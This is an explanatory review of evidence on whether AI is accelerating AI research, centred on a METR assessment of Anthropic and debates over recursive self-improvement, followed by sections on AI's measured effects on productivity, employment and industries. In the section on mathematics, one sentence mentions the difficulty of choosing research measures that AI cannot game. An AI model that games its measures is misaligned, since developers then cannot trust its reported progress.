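METR's assessment is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI development as a whole, not just some of its tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

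The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thinks most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger.

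When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for the benchmarks in its own index.

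Scores for unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise progressed at its old pace. The newer internal models make that hard to believe. However, METR saw only the scores for these models and did not ask to try them.

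METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. That figure is METR's judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

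Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was also redacted. The hidden evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and the team was not unanimous about the overall conclusion.

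METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. The conflict seems a smaller problem than the redactions.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The agreement between the two estimates only modestly supports either, since both rest largely on Anthropic's data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but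 thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

We can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic has sped up, but less confident about how much. All of the benchmark evidence also comes from well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to more open-ended work.

### Why faster staff do not mean equally fast progress

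In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Overall progress had only doubled. Both figures could be right, because progress depends on more than staff time.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the speed-up in labour that it implies. Better software is only one source of progress, and more training compute is the other. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to come three times as fast for the total to double:

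(½ × 3) + (½ × 1) = 2

If it supplied two-thirds, it has to come 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

Better software requires both research labour and compute for experiments. If both inputs matter equally, progress in software depends on the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the required speed-up in labour is currently 10 times.

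That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the match is weak confirmation. People voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little information about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

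Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the doubling it starts from. Suppose instead that overall progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, as METR found when it included all developers, and that AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase. If software used to supply half of all progress, the first two steps of the same calculation imply that labour sped up by a factor of only 2.7.

People also mean different things by "productivity". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition: a fourfold gain means AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times faster. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models met this standard in the spring, when staff were reporting a fourfold gain. An engineer who now finishes a day's coding in an hour could honestly report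 a large gain, even if they then spend the afternoon waiting for a training run.

### Anthropic's own measures of automation

Anthropic's figures show AI doing much more of the work than a year ago. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Tom's Hardware reported that by June, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software.

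Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks also rose, reaching 76 per cent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Success at this task is easy to check. A 52-fold speed-up on one piece of code doesn't make training as a whole 52 times cheaper, because the rest of training still costs as much as before.

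The most relevant measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, which looks like the start of rapid automation, though the remaining work may be harder to automate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If the work Claude leads leaves out those parts, the percentage overstates how close the company is to research without people.

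OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Spending this much suggests that OpenAI thought the agents were useful, but it doesn't show that they were.

### Tests of research without people

Results are more mixed in tests of AI working on its own. Cunningham and colleagues review results from system cards, the documents companies publish about new models, including those for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they seldom solved complex debugging problems. These results are hard to put on a common scale, and benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up when training a real model.

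The evidence on research judgement is mixed too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's. But they also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both AI's research taste and how it carried out the work.

AI is improving quickly enough that a weakness in one model may be gone from the next. The findings are also compatible with METR's, since AI can double a company's pace by helping people carry out their ideas and still be a poor researcher on its own. But the feedback loop needs AI that can also choose what to try and work out why an experiment failed. AI's weak taste and the debugging results suggest that it may struggle with both. If an AI researcher mistakes a bug for a discovery, it will base its next experiments on a false conclusion.

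### The argument from mathematics

Patel thinks AI will progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. In 2024, models could solve almost no problems in a high-school competition. In 2025, they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel credits AI's success in mathematics to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from many neighbouring fields, and argues that the same strengths matter in AI research.

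One objection is that AI has been good at proving things but much worse at asking new questions, a point Ord has made about mathematics. Patel accepts this, but argues that since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask profound questions, it may not need that ability to improve AI either. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them without new concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why.

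Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors published it in 2017, but other researchers had already identified attention, its central idea, as a way to pass information across long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If many advances are like this, an AI system that can draw on the whole literature and run nonstop should find them quickly. But one example can't show how many advances are like this, and it is much easier to see which ideas belonged together once someone has combined them successfully.

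Critics also question whether anyone can check AI research as easily as a proof. Cindy Wu objects that choosing a measure that AI can't game is most of the work of building general AI. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies that good measures already exist. For example, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Learning methods also tend to be general. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve translation, but the transformer also turned out to be good at generating images.

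Wu also points out that AI needs suitable training data, which Patel's measures do not supply. Patel cites a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields. This is a reasonable answer for pretraining, but it applies less to fields such as management or law, where someone still has to decide what counts as good work before a model can practise it.

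Patel's reply also leaves out that testing an idea in AI research can take much more computing than checking a proof. A computer can check each step of a proof as soon as an AI writes it, but a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new method works at scale. Small experiments take less computing, but they can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest. If so, some of the most valuable improvements hardly show up in small models, and AI systems doing research would miss them if they relied on small experiments. The debugging results also count against Patel's argument, because models did badly on those problems even though success was clear enough to score.

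Others doubt that the current approach will keep working. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might still not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, the chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that a model's weakest abilities hold back the rest. He said each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after about a month, and this cycle might repeat more times than people expect. Beren Millidge of Zyphra said AI might excel at everything people put into a training environment but still fail outside it, though he thought this unlikely. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten suggested that today's methods might be far from the best possible, so AI could perfect them and still hit a ceiling.

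These were answers to a question about what might go wrong, not forecasts. Schulman's answer fits the evidence best because it explains why staff can produce eight times as much code without the company's models improving eight times as fast. But each new model removes some of the previous one's weaknesses, so this bottleneck may not last long, though nobody knows how many weaknesses are left.

### Superintelligence within a year?

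Extrapolating from METR's findings, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". It would compound if better AI made researchers faster, so that they produced the next improvement sooner and sped up again. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

How fast AI advances from here depends heavily on whether the speedup compounds. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled over a year in which it made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, Anthropic would make the next ten years' worth in about 17 months, compared with five years if the pace stayed at twice the old rate. We can't tell from METR's data which will happen, because the data come from a period when people were still doing most of the important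 work.

Even compounding at this rate, one year would bring only about 3.4 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Reaching superintelligence within a year would therefore require either faster compounding or less progress than many people assume, and no one has a good way to measure how much progress is needed.

Cunningham and colleagues offer the best available check on whether the acceleration could sustain itself. Given their other estimates, each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared.

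Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes research 9 per cent more productive, a doubling makes it about 1.5 times as productive. But on their estimate that λ and β are about equal, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the growth rate steady. Progress would therefore slow down if hiring and compute stopped growing. At 15 per cent a point, the factor would be about 2, roughly enough to keep the growth rate steady.

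This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a self-sustaining explosion at the time of the calculation. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, and everything else stays the same, the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an explosion. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period when the effect was rising, and the calculation was published in September, before METR's assessment. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

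Cotra's extrapolation combines steps that have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Step | Evidence | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes Anthropic's researchers faster | Code output, use of agents, staff reports | Measured, but the size of the effect is unclear |
| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast | Benchmark scores on well-specified tasks | Measured, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 |
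| AI causes most of the increase | METR's judgement, largely from redacted evidence | Estimated |
| The acceleration sustains itself | Estimates of the feedback on both sides of the threshold | Assumed |
| AI takes over research judgement | Mixed results in public tests | Assumed |
| Gains in AI research extend to nearly all cognitive work | Some transfer between fields so far | Assumed |

Cotra's argument depends on every step in the table holding. A slower version, with superintelligence in three or four years, can still hold if some steps fall short. For example, people might supply the judgement for another year or two while AI did the rest of the research and companies kept buying compute.

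A feedback loop in AI research might not produce superintelligence as most people define it, a possibility that gets too little attention. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, and "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could become superhuman at mathematics, coding and improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at work where good data are scarce.

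Patel expects the gains to spread. He points out that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at almost everything, though it still can't do a video editor's job, and he thinks automated research could fit another advance of that size into a single year. But some skills may require practice in the world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes a limit he has proposed: developers of products such as self-driving cars have to wait for failures in real conditions before they can learn from them, and the public may not want to be test subjects. A faster algorithm would not remove that wait, though one that learned more from each failure would shorten it.

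AI companies could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing more about their research. Cunningham and colleagues need to know the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems that do research in order to estimate how strong the feedback is, but they found no public figures. The share is probably changing fast, since OpenAI said in July that the portion of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Ord also suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. A steady fall in these times would show that AI was shortening the loop, perhaps before the effect was clear in benchmark scores.

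## What has AI done to productivity and jobs so far?

AI has made people faster at many individual tasks, but most firms report no effect on their productivity or staffing. American productivity has grown faster since 2022, but AI probably accounts for only a small part of the speedup. Any effect on total employment is too small to distinguish from the effects of other causes. The best evidence of lost work concerns young people looking for their first office jobs.

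### Trials of AI at single tasks

Early studies found large gains. Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, reviews three of the best known. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Those with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour. Novices improved by 35 per cent, while the most experienced agents gained little or nothing. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks and worked 25 per cent faster. But they were less likely than consultants without it to get the right answer on work outside the model's abilities. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave a random group of professionals access to ChatGPT for writing assignments, which cut their time by 40 per cent and raised the quality of their work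 by 18 per cent.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old. The consulting and writing experiments also used short, self-contained assignments, so participants didn't have to fit their work into a large existing project.

In METR's 2025 trial (summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 2025), sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

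In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

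METR considers even these estimates unreliable, partly because developers who liked using AI often declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for fear that METR would make them do those tasks without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to record how long a task had taken.

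Most of these problems hide gains from AI, so the true speed-up was probably larger than METR measured. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across all tasks and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Both figures are far below the several-fold gains some programmers report, but developers may never have submitted the tasks with the largest gains. The trial suggests that experienced developers were probably no longer slower with AI by late 2025, but it can't show how much faster they were, and agents have improved a great deal since.

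### What executives report

Staff can work faster without their firm producing more, for example if the work then waits for someone's approval. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked nearly 6,000 senior executives about AI's effect on their whole firm. The surveys ran from November 2025 to January 2026 in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and central banks run three of the four surveys. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, which helps keep out the impostors who often answer paid online surveys.

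About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 per cent of executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. (Accounts of the paper's first version, including Hazan's, put the productivity figure at "more than 80 per cent".) To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted each effect of more than 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent and each smaller one as 2.5 per cent. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 per cent over three years and left employment almost unchanged.

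Executives could easily miss a small gain, though one of 10 per cent would be much harder to overlook. Few could tell whether AI had raised sales per employee by 1 per cent while prices, customers and staff were all changing, and someone unsure would probably choose "no impact". The three-year period also starts around the time ChatGPT came out, so it includes many months when most firms had barely tried AI.

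The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 per cent and reducing employment by 0.7 per cent. American executives expect a 2.3 per cent rise in productivity and a 1.2 per cent fall in employment, while employees in the United States think AI will raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. Executives on these panels have predicted their own sales and staffing fairly well a year ahead, but that record comes from ordinary business conditions.

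*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. But larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth. The survey also found that routine clerical roles were declining and relative demand for skilled technical staff was rising.

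McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) gives a somewhat more favourable figure. In its August survey, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is consistent with Yotzov and colleagues' findings, because a company can increase its profit without selling more per employee, for instance by paying outside agencies less. But if AI were already transforming most companies, the share reporting an effect should have been rising.

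### How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work?

The highest estimate of AI use is more than ten times the lowest. The table combines figures from Yotzov and colleagues, including earlier estimates they collected, with newer ones from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), which reports Census Bureau data.

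| Who is counted | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses (Census Bureau) | February 2024 | 5% |
| The same, weighted by employment | February 2024 | 9% |
| American businesses (Census Bureau) | December 2025 | 18% |
| American businesses (Census Bureau) | Late 2026 | About 25% |
| American firms (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 | 78% |
| Organisations using AI in at least one business function (McKinsey) | 2025 | 88% |
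| American employees, at least a few times a year (Gallup) | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| American employees, daily (Gallup) | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |

Timing explains some of the differences, but two surveys of American firms taken a month apart still put AI use at 78 and 18 per cent. Much of that gap probably comes from the questions. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies, from text generation to robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted any firm that used at least one. The Census Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. A builder whose office manager sometimes drafts letters with ChatGPT would count as a user under the first definition but probably not under the second.

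Estimates of AI use also depend on the sample and on how often people must use AI to be counted. Most businesses are small, and small firms use AI less, so counting businesses gives a lower figure than weighting them by employment. In Gallup's results, the share of employees using AI falls from 53 to 16 per cent when the required frequency rises from "a few times a year" to "daily".

None of these shares measure how much of the work involves AI, which matters most for the economy. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, and 28 per cent did not use it in a typical week. American employees averaged about 1.8 hours.

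Suppose, then, that AI saves 30 per cent of the time on 4 per cent of a firm's work. For every 100 hours the firm used to need:

hours saved = 100 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 1.2

Work that took 100 hours now takes 98.8. If staff use the time saved as productively as the rest of their hours, output rises by 1.2 per cent (100 ÷ 98.8 − 1). Even if AI did that 4 per cent of the work instantly, output would rise by only 4.2 per cent. Hazan also cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday in which people spent 37 to 40 per cent of the time AI saved them on checking and correcting its output. If the 30 per cent saving doesn't account for this checking and correcting, the 1.2 per cent gain falls to about 0.7 per cent.

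A trial can therefore find a 30 per cent saving while the average executive notices nothing. This could change quickly. If the same saving applied to half of all work, output would rise by 18 per cent.

Economists use similar reasoning for whole economies. Under Hulten's theorem, a technology raises total factor productivity by roughly the share of the economy it affects times the fraction of costs it saves there. Daron Acemoglu used this approach to estimate that AI would add at most 0.66 per cent in total to American total factor productivity over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to add 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth each year for a decade. The theorem works well for small changes, so Acemoglu's method suits what AI has done so far. It is much weaker for ten-year forecasts, because it depends on guessing which tasks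 AI will be able to do, and AI can already do more than many people expected when he made the estimate.

### Has AI raised national productivity?

American productivity growth has picked up. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson puts it at about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and 2.2 per cent since mid-2022. If the extra 0.7 points lasted a decade, income per person would be 7 per cent higher than otherwise. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show a similar rise, from 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.3 per cent since.

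AI almost certainly didn't start the faster productivity growth, which began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and founding businesses unusually often as the pandemic ended, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. AI could be contributing now, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

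Executives at American firms reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.24 to 0.29 per cent over three years. By this rough estimate, AI added about 0.1 percentage points a year, or about a seventh of the pickup in productivity growth. The true contribution could be larger if many executives overlooked small gains, and use of AI has grown since they answered.

If AI were behind the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Contributions rose more in sectors that use more AI, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation because its productivity growth sped up a lot while it used little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that excluding an inconvenient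 sector is risky with so few to compare. Even a clearer correlation would prove little about AI's effect, because firms used hardly any generative AI for most of 2019–25. The sectors that adopted it first may be those that were already good at using software.

Another approach divides productivity growth among its sources. Hazan reports a calculation by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues in which software and AI account for half of the 2 per cent average growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. Most of that contribution could come from ordinary programs, because the calculation covers all software and starts five years before ChatGPT, though it is sometimes taken as an early sign of AI's effect.

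The jump in productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 doesn't settle whether AI has raised productivity either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised that quarter's annual rate up from 3.6 per cent, and the revision alone is nearly twice as large as the pickup economists are trying to explain.

These figures limit how large AI's effect on measured output can have been. Productivity is about 3 per cent higher than it would be if it had kept growing at 1.5 per cent a year since mid-2022. AI's contribution could exceed that only if growth would have slowed without it, or if official statistics are missing a lot of output, as they may while firms are still reorganising. So the data make a 20 per cent gain to date very unlikely, but they can't distinguish a gain of 0.3 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

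### Has AI reduced employment or pay?

The most detailed evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to administrative records. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared changes in earnings and hours among people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that did not.

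Humlum and Vestergaard's updated paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and can rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. The 2025 version estimated average time savings of 3 per cent, so workers can't have received the full value of the time they saved as higher pay.

Work did change in other ways. Employers created new tasks, such as checking AI's output and building AI into existing systems. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that people who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, though too few moved to raise average earnings. In a summary of the study, Humlum warns that anyone looking only at headline employment and wages "will miss the transformation already underway". The results are convincing for chatbots in 2024, but they are limited evidence about the effects of agents that finish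 a day's work unaided, which hardly anyone had then.

American payroll data show a more worrying result for young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited by Yotzov and colleagues, used records from the payroll company ADP to estimate that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16 per cent. They accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company shrinking after overhiring would not produce this result by itself.

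The 16 per cent fall is relative, so it doesn't necessarily mean that jobs were lost. Relative employment would fall by that much if jobs for young people grew by 19 per cent in less exposed occupations and stayed the same in exposed ones. The estimate is also consistent with the Danish one. If young workers make up 5 per cent of an occupation, losing 16 per cent of them would reduce its workforce by only 0.8 per cent, a fall too small for Humlum and Vestergaard to rule out.

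The largest estimate of lost jobs came out in November 2026. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. It was published by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the earlier trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* attributes the 1.5 million "missing" jobs to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs.

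The researchers name AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing fits the last two well. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) dated the start of job losses in finance, information and professional services to late 2022, before AI could have replaced many office workers. Interest rates had risen sharply that year. But neither interest rates nor the end of the hiring boom easily explains the ADP result, since both should also affect a firm's older and less exposed staff.

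The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the gap shrinks by nearly half. In November 2025, executives at American firms estimated that AI had lowered their employment by 0.09 per cent, which would be only about 120,000 of roughly 135 million private-sector jobs. Executives may not recognise every job that AI led them not to fill, and the figure is a year old, but the true loss would have to be twelve times their estimate for AI to explain the whole gap.

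If AI does reduce employment, the effect should appear first in slower hiring, because not replacing someone who leaves is easier than dismissing them. British executives who expect AI to cut their workforce told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Irwin and Brown report that in American industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The entry-level share across the whole economy hardly changed.

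Employers give a different account. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46 per cent said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025, and 13 per cent said it fell. But these figures count employers rather than jobs, so deep cuts at a few large companies could outweigh one extra hire at each of many small ones. AI also may not have caused the increases at firms that use it. The payroll data are better evidence because they record whom firms employed. They suggest that AI has already made it harder for young people to start a career in the occupations most exposed to it, even though total employment has barely changed.

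## Which industries have changed, and which have not?

Software has changed most, because AI can write a program and quickly test whether it works. AI has also flooded music services with new songs, though people seldom play them. Customer-support staff resolve more enquiries an hour with AI's help, and scientists say it saves them most of a working day each week. But hospitals still leave diagnosis to doctors, and AI has barely changed how builders build houses.

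An industry can change in four ways that don't always happen together: output can rise, prices can fall, established firms can lose revenue, and employment can fall. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write an advertising jingle, and composers halve their prices. If clients then order twice as many jingles, total revenue and working hours stay the same. If clients order no extra jingles, revenue and hours both halve.

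Use of AI also varies widely between industries. In Canada, firms in information and culture, professional and technical services, and finance and insurance are much more likely than others to use it, according to a briefing guide by Brookings (2026), an American research organisation. Farms, hotels and restaurants are among the least likely. *From Hype to Output* (Wyonch, 2026) reports that only about 12 per cent of Canadian businesses use AI, and that many say it isn't relevant to their work.

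| Industry | What AI can do | How much people use it | Measured result | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Write, test and rebuild programs | Heavily | Much more code, but mixed results in trials | Review, maintenance, customers' reluctance to switch |
| Customer support | Answer routine enquiries and suggest replies to staff | Hard to compare, since some tools help staff and others replace them | About 15% more issues resolved per hour at one firm | Unusual cases and costly mistakes |
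| Music | Produce songs that most listeners can't tell from human ones | Over half of uploads to Deezer on peak days | 1–3% of streams | Listeners' attention, and what services recommend |
| Medicine | Diagnose simulated cases better than generalist doctors | Mostly in trials, for diagnosis | No demonstrated benefit to patients yet | Proof of safety, liability, regulation |
| Scientific research | Search, write, code and suggest hypotheses | Daily by nearly half of surveyed scientists | Nearly 7 hours saved a week, by their own estimate | Experiments and checking |
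| Finance and insurance | Analyse documents, write code, help assess risks | Heavily, compared with other industries | Unclear | Legal and reputational risk |
| Construction | Help with designs, schedules and paperwork | Mainly in the office | Higher revenue and pay from building data centres, not from using AI | Physical work on varied sites |

### Software

The hobby of rebuilding video game code has changed especially fast. Studios sell games as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. To recover readable source code, volunteers write their own version of each piece and work on it until it converts to machine code that exactly matches the original. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a site where volunteers shared tools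 and tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because AI had destroyed the community.

AI suits this work because the comparison is quick, costs almost nothing and needs no human judgement. An agent can keep rewriting a piece of code until it matches, and failed attempts do no harm. But matching code can still be hard to read, and it isn't guaranteed to make the game run well on a new machine. The site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, says that good results still take human guidance and review, and complains that people using AI rush out barely functional versions while volunteers are still working on the code.

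Those volunteers worked for free, so the change has had almost no effect on anyone's revenue. Paid software could be affected next. In the same month, people released AI-written clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office that mostly worked. The originals cost hundreds of dollars a year. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that software engineers keep saying the subscription model is dying.

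That is evidence of what engineers fear, not of falling prices or sales. Companies also pay Microsoft for security updates, technical support and files that open properly on a client's computer, which a hobbyist's clone can't easily offer. Small game developers have less protection. They say people regularly use AI to copy their games, and a player can switch to a copy without retraining staff or converting files. If AI drives down software prices, it will probably do so first for simple products like these.

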